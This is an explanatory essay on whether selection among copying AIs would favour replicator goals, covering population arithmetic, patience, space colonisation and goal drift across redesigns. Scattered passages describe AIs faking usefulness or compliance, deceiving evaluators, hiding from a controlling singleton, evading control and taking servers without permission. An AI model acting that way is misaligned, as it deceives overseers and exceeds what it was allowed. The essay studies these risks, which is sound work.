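Δz̄ = (0.01 × 0.99 × 0.02) / 1.0002 ≈ 0.0002

This raises the share from 1% to only about 1.02%. But the ratio of replicators to other AIs, which starts at 1 to 99, grows by 2% every generation. They make up half the population when

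1.02ᵗ = 99, so t = ln 99 / ln 1.02 ≈ 232

After another 232 generations or so, they make up 99%. The time needed depends heavily on the size of their advantage:

| Extra copies per generation | Generations to grow from 1% to half |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 4,600 |
| 2% | About 232 |
| 20% | About 25 |
| 100% | About 7 |

The same arithmetic applies to any goal. If paperclip maximisers leave 2% more copies than every other kind of AI, including those that value replication for its own sake, the paperclip maximisers will eventually outnumber all the others.

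### Where new goals come from

Replicators can spread only if the population already contains some or new ones appear. Random copying errors are unlikely to produce new ones. Bostrom notes that error-checking can make random changes to digital copies negligible. Yudkowsky describes a stricter safeguard for tiny self-copying machines, which is to encrypt the copying instructions so that changing a single bit scrambles all of them. An error would then ruin the instructions instead of producing a slightly different machine.

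However, selection can still change a mixed population whose members copy themselves exactly, so replicators that make up 1% of it can take over without any new variants. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post gives the example of self-copying nanobots that keep replicating until a separate circuit switches them off. If one mutant's offspring lacked a working circuit, they could multiply out of control, even though selection had not built anything complicated.

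Bostrom points out that even if AIs were copied exactly, learning and recombination would still produce new variants. Two instances of the archive AI might learn different lessons from their work, for example, and someone might combine parts of both in a third. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research notes that evolving AIs could pass on acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for useful mutations.

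These changes could help replicators appear, but they could also stop them from taking over. Suppose 1% of a replicator's copies lose the goal of replicating, and no other AI gains it. With a 2% advantage, the replicators' share levels off at 49%. If 2% of the copies lose it instead, the replicators eventually die out. A goal that leads to fewer copies but passes to them more reliably can therefore outcompete one that leads to more. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) describes a similar effect in biology, which experiments with viruses have confirmed.

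In *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, Berglas assumes that changes will mostly favor replication. He imagines several superintelligent paperclip-makers, one of which accidentally loses its goal and falls back on an "intrinsic" goal of existing. It no longer wastes resources on paperclips, so it displaces the others. He compares giving an AI any other goal to balancing a pencil on its point, because the pencil will eventually fall and won't stand up again by itself.

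It is unclear why an AI that lost its goal would have another one underneath. If someone deleted a paperclip maximiser's utility function, every outcome would be worth the same to it, and it would have no reason to copy itself or even to keep running. Berglas supports his claim with the example of a toaster, which is thrown away if it doesn't make toast. Throwing away broken toasters explains why working ones are common, but it does not give toasters a goal of existing.

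AIs that design their own successors could change much faster than AIs that copy themselves. Harris models them as a branching tree of programs in which each AI designs the ones that come after it. An AI's fitness is determined by how much computing power people give its descendants. Average fitness does not have to rise. If each AI designs only one successor, and each successor is slightly less fit than its designer, fitness keeps falling.

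Harris proves that average fitness will approach the highest reachable level if that level is finite and every AI has at least some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as the AI that produced it and only ever makes more copies of itself. Locked copies preserve good designs even if later designs are worse, and the fittest eventually outgrow the rest. Exact copying therefore helps selection, as long as something else supplies new designs. But the fittest AIs are those whose descendants people give the most computing power, and these AIs need not value copies at all.

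Boudry and Friederich add that AIs can borrow improvements from unrelated AIs, which weakens selection between families. If replicators found a faster way to copy themselves and all the other AIs adopted it, the replicators would lose that advantage.

### Whether there is enough time

Yudkowsky doubts that selection will always have enough generations. In one of his examples, a gene with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread. Companies compete and sometimes spin off new companies, but much of a company's character comes from its executives, who cannot be duplicated. If a company's great-great-grandchild hardly resembles it, each company reflects only about four generations of selection.

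Nanodevices could copy themselves accurately for thousands of generations, but they might run out of material long before that. Yudkowsky imagines one that makes a copy in 999.99999 seconds instead of the usual 1,000. If its descendants started at 1% of the population, they would need about 660 million doublings, or roughly 21,000 years, to reach half. The visible universe doesn't contain nearly enough matter for that many doublings.

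AIs could run out of hardware in the same way. Suppose their number doubles 30 times, growing about a billionfold, before they fill every available computer. Replicators that started at 1% of the population with a 2% advantage per generation would then make up only 1.8%. After that, their share could grow only as new instances replaced old ones. They would need about 17 more years to reach half if the whole population turned over once a month, or just over eight days if it turned over every hour.

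Fast turnover counts as selection only if different AIs compete for the space. A company that restarts the same AI every hour runs 24 generations a day, but the AI's goals do not change.

### Who decides which AIs multiply

Boudry and Friederich compare present AI development to domestication. Both wild and farm animals meet Lewontin's conditions, but people decide which farm animals breed. Boudry (2025) gives the example of dogs in *The Selfish Machine*, a shorter version of the argument. Most breeders select strongly against aggression towards people, so competition between dogs has made them friendlier. Similarly, AI companies can compete ruthlessly to sell safe, obedient AIs. Boudry also points to aviation, a competitive industry that became much safer because passengers cared about safety.

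Domestication is a good objection to the claim that any competition between AIs will make them selfish. It is weaker against the claim that terminal replicators could spread, because customers choose AIs by their behavior. A replicator that realized people copy useful AIs would try to be useful, so customers might like it as much as an AI that wanted to help them. Domestication would then give replicators no special advantage, but it would not remove them either.

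People can also reward the wrong behavior. Harris shows that if an AI can gain computing power both by being useful and by deceiving its evaluators, evolution will select for both. He suggests that objective tests might be safer than human judgment.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs could become dangerous if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision. The disagreement is mostly about how close this is. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry classes the evolutionary techniques developers now use as domestication, because people set the benchmarks and control reproduction at every stage. He also argued in a published commentary that Müller and colleagues overstate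 how close we are to a dangerous Darwinian regime.

In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible harm. The principle gives a reason to prepare, but it isn't evidence that AIs are about to escape human control. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) makes the more practical suggestion of setting measurable thresholds that regulators can use to judge when an AI system has become able to evolve.

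Selection might even favor AIs that make sacrifices for people. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, consider families of AIs that share weights and infrastructure, so that one failure can affect them all. Helping people slows an AI's reproduction in normal times, but it can protect the family, because after a failure people may prefer to restore the AIs that have helped them.

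For example, suppose normal years alternate with failure years. Instances that devote themselves to spreading triple in a normal year, but only a fifth of them survive a failure. Instances that help people do not multiply, but people restore all of them after a failure. In the mixed family below, each instance has a 62.5% chance of being a helper, and this chance stays the same from year to year.

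| Family | Normal year | Failure year | Both years together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only spreaders | × 3 | × 0.2 | × 0.6 |
| Only helpers | × 1 | × 1 | × 1 |
| Mixed | × 1.75 | × 0.7 | × 1.225 |

The mixed family is the only one that grows. If people restored spreaders as readily as helpers, the family of spreaders would triple every two years and easily outgrow the others. It would also outgrow them if AIs could restore themselves.

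Lo and Zhao find several ways the advantage of helping could disappear. AIs might invest in restoring themselves, or become so numerous that people could restore only a few. People might also stop checking which AIs were helpful, since checking takes effort and the benefits are shared with everyone else. When evaluation is imperfect, harsh penalties can favor AIs that only look compliant or that evade control. Even if human control produces helpful AIs, selection can undo this once the restrictions end.

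A singleton could control selection more completely than competing companies. Bostrom suggests in his 2004 paper that a singleton could use taxes or subsidies, for example, to change which types do best. In the earlier example, deleting 3% of the replicators' copies each generation would turn their 2% advantage into a disadvantage of about 1%. But the singleton would have to recognise the replicators, which would have a reason to hide. It would also have to prevent its own goals from drifting.

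Hanson agrees that a strong, civilisation-wide government could stop or greatly slow evolution, and he sees no other way to avoid his conclusion. His prediction therefore depends on no government doing this. He dislikes the idea of such a government because he fears that a civilisation under it would slowly rot, and he thinks this solution could last only until we met expanding alien civilisations.

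### Selection among an AI's parts

Another argument, known as *substrate-needs convergence*, holds that selection would escape control even if there were only one AI, because it would act on the AI's parts. A self-sufficient AI would have to keep replacing its hardware and updating its code. Some parts would happen to have side effects that helped create the conditions for making more parts like them, and those parts would become more common. Error correction would remove only the side effects that the AI could detect, so the others would build up. Because computers and people need very different conditions, proponents expect the process to end in human extinction, whatever the AI's goals.

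Critics reply that an intelligent AI could redesign itself much faster than blind selection could change it. Yudkowsky's conditions are also a problem for the argument, because the side effects would have to vary between parts, persist through many rounds of replacement, and make a real difference to which parts the AI replaced.

Proponents respond that selection can work quickly when it puts existing parts to new uses. This is fair, since selection would not have to start from nothing, but it does not show that harmful side effects would build up faster than the AI could find and remove them. *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’* also disputes Yudkowsky's account of how evolution works.

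Even if they did, the AI's goals might stay the same. Suppose cooling equipment that dries out the surrounding land lasts longer and so becomes standard. The land would get drier, but no AI would have come to value copies of itself.

### Behavior that spreads without the goal

Humans show that selection can produce intelligent planners without giving them the goal of spreading their genes. Most people want things like food, sex, affection and status, and many use contraception to avoid having children they could afford. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes the values of living things as "vicarious selectors", a term from the psychologist Donald T. Campbell for inner standards that stand in for natural selection. Hunger, for example, makes an animal look for food before it starves, even if the animal knows nothing about fitness.

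Such stand-ins can stop working when the environment changes. A desire for sex used to lead to children fairly reliably, but contraception has weakened the connection. Hanson could reply that human evolution is unfinished, and that people who want large families for their own sake will become more common if their children inherit the desire. Our ancestors also could not have aimed to spread their genes, because they did not know that genes existed. Language models are trained on text about copying, and a developer could deliberately train one to value it. Terminal replicators might therefore appear much more easily among AIs than they did among animals.

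But Hanson expects explicit replicators because they adapt better than creatures that rely on habits, and the archive AI does not rely on habits either. If the operators start checking idle servers, it can look for a safer one just as a replicator would, because it wants its catalogue finished. Selection favors replicators over planners like this only if the replicators leave more copies. If patient planners with other goals copy themselves just as much, the covariance in Price's equation is zero, and replicators that start at 1% of the population have no tendency to become more common.

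## Whether planners with other goals can keep pace

Replicators can take over a population only if AIs with other goals leave fewer copies. In 2013, the AI researcher Paul Christiano questioned whether they would. He imagined one agent that wants to fill the universe with copies of itself and another that wants to fill it with happy people. If the second agent started creating happy people right away, its rival would take everything else. It would do better to gather resources just as quickly, or work with others to contain the rival, and create the happy people later.

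Suppose a replicator and the archive AI each start with one server, and each server earns enough in a month to pay for another. If both spend everything on growth, each has about a million servers after 20 months. A less patient archive AI, which uses a tenth of its servers' time for cataloguing, multiplies its servers by 1.9 a month instead of 2 and ends up with about 376,000. The patient AI has catalogued nothing by then, but its million servers could match the impatient AI's 20 months of cataloguing in little more than a day.

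Christiano concluded that selection favors patient agents, whatever they want. Patient investors end up with more money than impatient ones. People who care what government will look like in a century use their influence to shape it, while others use theirs to win current arguments. He expects narrowly selfish desires to lose influence over time and thinks the future will probably be more altruistic than the present.

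Evolution seems to have worked differently so far, and Christiano gives two reasons. Animals rarely work backwards from a distant goal, so they multiply only if more immediate drives lead them to. Parents also can't choose their children's values, just as a charitable foundation can't stop its values from drifting towards those of the people it hires. A planning AI can work backwards from a distant goal, and its exact copies share its values.

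### How much patience selection favors

Rogers (1994), in *Evolution of time preference by natural selection*, worked out how strongly people should prefer earlier benefits if natural selection shaped that preference. Suppose a mother gives up something now so that her daughter can have a benefit one generation later, at the same age. The daughter shares only half of her mother's genes, so the later benefit has to be twice as large for selection to favor the trade. If *T* is the length of a generation and *i* is the yearly discount rate,

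e^(iT) = 2, so i = ln 2 / T

Halving once per generation of 28.9 years is a rate of about 2.4% a year. The halving does not apply when the same person makes the sacrifice and receives the benefit.

Rogers assumed that the human population hardly grew for most of its history. In a growing population, its growth rate has to be added to the discount rate, because an early descendant has more time to leave descendants of its own. If *r* is the share of genes in common and ρ (rho) is the growth rate, the formula becomes

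i = ln(1/r) / T + ρ

For AIs that copy themselves exactly, *r* is 1, so only the growth rate is left. Once the AIs have filled all the available hardware, selection no longer favors any discounting. While they are still multiplying, selection favors making copies early. The patient archive AI does this because it needs servers soon, even though it can wait for its catalogue.

### Locusts and Eudaimonians

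Carl Shulman applied this reasoning to space in 2012. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start colonising an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The *Locusts* care only about expanding as fast as possible. The *Eudaimonians*, named after the Greek word for flourishing, want to use the stars to support huge numbers of people with rich, happy lives. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would expand almost exactly as fast, because they could delay creating those lives until they had reached the most distant accessible galaxies.

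The Eudaimonians' probes would have to carry instructions for what to do at the end. But any probe already needs an AI, astronomical data and a library of technology, which might take up many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Shulman guessed that the extra instructions would add about a billionth to the stored data. Since that data might be only a small part of the probe's mass, he suggested that the instructions might slow it by one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, or about four days at close to the speed of light. Chance events such as meteorite impacts would make a bigger difference.

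With unlimited space, even this handicap would eventually be decisive. If the civilisations started 10 light-years apart, the Locusts would gain a lead of that size after travelling 10 trillion light-years. But the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, and Shulman put the limit at a few billion light-years.

The Locusts might also gain speed by being wasteful, for example by dismantling whole solar systems to build rockets. Shulman expected the Eudaimonians to do the same at first, because a faster probe could claim many more galaxies for later use. As unclaimed space ran out, extra speed would matter less, and they would have no reason to use up the resources of the last places they reached.

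Hanson replied in the comments and largely agreed. He wrote that a civilisation controlling much of the early frontier can also control much of what is left at the end, if it competes as hard as everyone else and consumes only resources that have fallen too far behind the frontier to matter. He added that this takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a person with that much patience.

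Hanson had described a weaker version of the same effect in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), which predicts how our descendants might live near the edge of a wave of colonisation. Colonists travel between "oases", such as stars, and after many generations only those with close to the fastest strategy are still at the front, devoting almost no resources to luxuries. A colony that has fallen far behind can leave a few settlers in place without slowing its relatives at the front much, so competition selects against this only weakly. Hanson also assumes that conquering a developed oasis would not be worth the resources it took, so the first settlers can keep it indefinitely. The long-term inhabitants of a region could then have almost any goals, depending on whom the passing colonists happened to leave behind.

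The Eudaimonians need the same security. If they had to use all their resources on defence, they would have none left for happy lives. Shulman thinks the distances between stars would protect them, although they might have to use their resources quickly instead of saving them for trillions of years. Hanson is less sure, because long-distance weapons might destroy an oasis using few resources, even if they could not capture it. Each copy must also preserve the Eudaimonians' final instructions, since a probe that lost them would become a Locust. Shulman expects error correction to make such losses extremely rare.

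### Goals with a recurring cost

Patience helps only with spending that an AI can put off. Suppose the archive AI refuses to use any server without permission, so it multiplies its servers by only 1.8 a month while a replicator doubles its own. It is at a 10% disadvantage every month, however long it is willing to wait for its catalogue. If a goal reduces an AI's growth by a fraction *c* in each generation, then after *n* generations

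size relative to a replicator's population = (1 − c)ⁿ

The AI has almost as many copies as the replicator after a thousand generations when *c* is a trillionth, but when *c* is 10%, it has only 12% as many after 20 generations and less than 0.003% as many after 100.

In *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, Buhler (2023) argues that some values are better suited to expansion than others. For example, an agent that hates causing "space pollution" will probably colonise less than one that values spreading for its own sake. Buhler accepts Shulman's point that many agents would expand first and pursue their other values later, so the strength of selection depends on which values we compare.

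Whether planners with other goals can keep pace also depends on how many ways there are to succeed. A commenter on Buhler's post imagines that a civilisation can reach the best possible technology only by covering half of its planets with computer chips. A civilisation unwilling to do this would lose to those that were willing. The commenter's more realistic example is technology that requires programs capable of suffering. If there were another way to get the same technology, a civilisation that objected to suffering could use it and might still keep up.

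In a 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed the *strategy-stealing assumption*, the idea that agents with good values can copy whatever strategy works for their rivals. He thinks it may well be false in important ways. Good agents might refuse to lie or steal, or the most effective strategy might cause the suffering they want to prevent. They might also have to protect something fragile, such as biological humans.

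Carlsmith worries most about Locusts. If burning each galaxy they reached made their probes 1% faster, Locusts that had travelled 5 billion light-years would be 50 million light-years ahead of a civilisation that refused to burn galaxies. A paperclip maximiser and the Eudaimonians could agree not to burn galaxies, because both would have more to use afterwards. The Locusts would reject the deal, since they have no other use for a galaxy. The Eudaimonians could match their speed only by burning galaxies too, which would leave less for happy lives. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require someone to stop agents like this from becoming powerful, though he finds the amount of control involved frightening.

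Some goals also require an AI to use resources early. If damp is destroying the archive's papers, the archive AI can't wait 20 months to start cataloguing them. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives another example in *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. An AI that cares a little about people can usually build up its power first and help them later. But if competing AIs generated so much energy that the oceans boiled, it would have to build enormous shelters for people straight away. If it were willing to devote only a millionth of its resources to people, that might not be enough to build them. Greenblatt is fairly optimistic that AIs would coordinate before things got that bad.

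### Planners that stop too soon

A satisficer may stop at two instances, and a myopic AI may make no copies. After 20 doublings, a replicator that started with one instance would outnumber the satisficer by about 500,000 to one. If the satisficer's two servers were secure, it could keep working indefinitely, but it would be a tiny part of the population.

Selection can remove goals that are easy to satisfy or that concern only the near future, even if it gives replicators no advantage over patient maximisers. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible in a million years can keep up, but one that wants a few paperclips by Friday probably can't, unless it keeps copying itself to check the paperclips.

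Eli Tyre, another participant in the LessWrong discussion, argues that long-term rationality and values that favor copying can substitute for each other. An AI may leave many copies because it likes making them, or because it understands that they will help it reach another goal. An AI that does badly on both counts will lose to its rivals. Tyre tentatively expects the earliest AIs to be about as short-sighted and inconsistent as people, so selection will act more strongly on their values. Later AIs will plan better, and selection will act more on their patience and rationality.

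How far replicators spread depends on how soon other planners catch up. Suppose replicators start at 1% of the population, and short-sighted planners leave 10% fewer copies than replicators do because they miss some chances to make a useful copy. If the planners learn to spot all of these chances after ten generations, replicators will have reached only about 2.8% of the population. If it takes 100 generations, they will have reached more than 99%. In either case, the replicators' share then stops growing, but the planners' improvement does not reduce it.

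Greenblatt objected that any AI can seek long-term power as a means to its other goals, so selection should not remove a small concern for people. Tyre agrees for AIs that plan well, but thinks this concern could disappear earlier, while AIs still plan badly. He thinks it is more likely to survive if AIs become patient within a few generations. It would also help if they soon learned to make agreements that protected them from all-out competition.

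Nobody knows how many such generations there will be. One commenter on Buhler's post thinks the selection is fairly weak so far, because the people competing to control advanced AI seem only somewhat more eager for power than average. Buhler replies that the race to expand into space has hardly begun, and that selection could become much stronger once it does.

### Whether competition favors intelligence instead

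Replicators might also lose to AIs that value something more useful than copies. The pseudonymous writer lumpenspace argues in *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) that competition favors AIs that value intelligence itself. The writer accepts that a highly intelligent AI could have a very strange goal and need not be kind to people, but disputes that an AI would keep a simple goal, such as making paperclips, while competing with rivals and repeatedly improving itself.

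According to lumpenspace, keeping a goal like making paperclips puts an AI at a disadvantage. The AI has to work out what "paperclip" means each time its understanding of the world changes, and reject changes to its motives that would make it more adaptable. It also has to defend itself against rivals without these burdens. On this view, an AI that fills the universe with identical objects has stopped improving, and more intelligent rivals will overtake it. The same would apply to an AI that only wants more copies of itself.

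The essay doesn't estimate how much of a disadvantage other goals would be, and a patient paperclip maximiser could probably keep its disadvantage small. It doesn't need an exact definition of a paperclip while it is still collecting resources, just as the Eudaimonians' probes don't need a detailed plan for a happy life until they stop expanding. An AI that valued intelligence for its own sake would also be at a disadvantage, because it would sometimes make itself more intelligent when copying itself would be more useful.

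One commenter on the essay cited the success of ants to argue that small, simple agents might defeat very intelligent ones by being fast, numerous and varied, if they copied themselves quickly and stole useful mechanisms from one another. The reply was that ants are not competing with us for control of the universe, and that if they were, people could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt. Another critic argued that thinking uses energy, so selection removes any intelligence that doesn't bring in at least as much energy as it uses. Once there was nothing useful left to discover, this critic said, the winners might be the least intelligent probes that could still spread. A defender of the essay answered that intelligence also brings in energy, and that humans, who think more than any other species on Earth, already control the most.

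lumpenspace also suggests that an AI capable of defeating all its rivals would notice that its goal was an accident of training. But the AI could notice this and keep the goal anyway. People know that their desires came from evolution, and most of them still want food and affection.

Other critics said the essay misunderstood the orthogonality thesis, which is about the minds someone could build and does not predict which would win a competition. They seem right about the thesis, but this does not answer the claim about selection. lumpenspace names some results that would count against that claim, such as AIs with rigid, narrow goals regularly beating intelligence-seeking AIs in complex environments.

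### Keeping a goal through many redesigns

A patient planner benefits from waiting only if its goal lasts until it is ready to use the resources it has saved. It can easily preserve its goal by making exact copies of itself, but if its rivals keep improving, it may have to design better successors and make sure they still share its goal.

Some people think values will stay tied to competition indefinitely. They argue that planners with other goals can imitate a replicator's strategy, but must check what each successor wants. An agent that is happy for any successor to have power can skip these checks and experiment more freely with new designs. One proponent, who gives continued competition over values at least a 30% chance, compares such an agent to countries that founded colonies. The colonies often broke away, but some became so powerful that they spread their founders' influence anyway.

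A critic of this view replied that checking a successor takes very little effort compared with the benefit of a good one. An AI might need only a few redesigns to learn how to pass on its goal reliably, after which later ones would be much easier. The proponent thinks each new generation could be as hard to align as the last. A superintelligence could probably align a mind of human ability in five minutes, but it might struggle to align another superintelligence. As Salib also argues, an AI may not understand its own goal well enough to pass it on.

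Skipping the checks also has a drawback, because successors can lose any goal, including the goal of having powerful successors. Suppose checks always work but use up 5% of an AI's growth in each generation, and 10% of unchecked successors lose the goal. Relative to an AI with neither problem, the number of successors that still have the goal is multiplied each generation by 0.95 with checks and by 0.9 without them, so checking is better. If only 2% of unchecked successors lose the goal, the multiplier without checks is 0.98, and skipping them is better. But a paperclip maximiser can make the same calculation and skip the checks when that is better, as long as successors that stop wanting paperclips do not turn against it.

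An agent that wants its successors to have power therefore has an advantage only if its goal survives redesign more often than a more precise goal would. That is plausible, since a successor could change in many ways and still seek power, while relatively few changes would preserve the exact goal of a paperclip maximiser. But only agents that don't mind what their successors are like have this advantage. A terminal replicator that counts only exact copies of itself has at least as much to check as a paperclip maximiser, and it may refuse a better design because the new system would not count as a copy.
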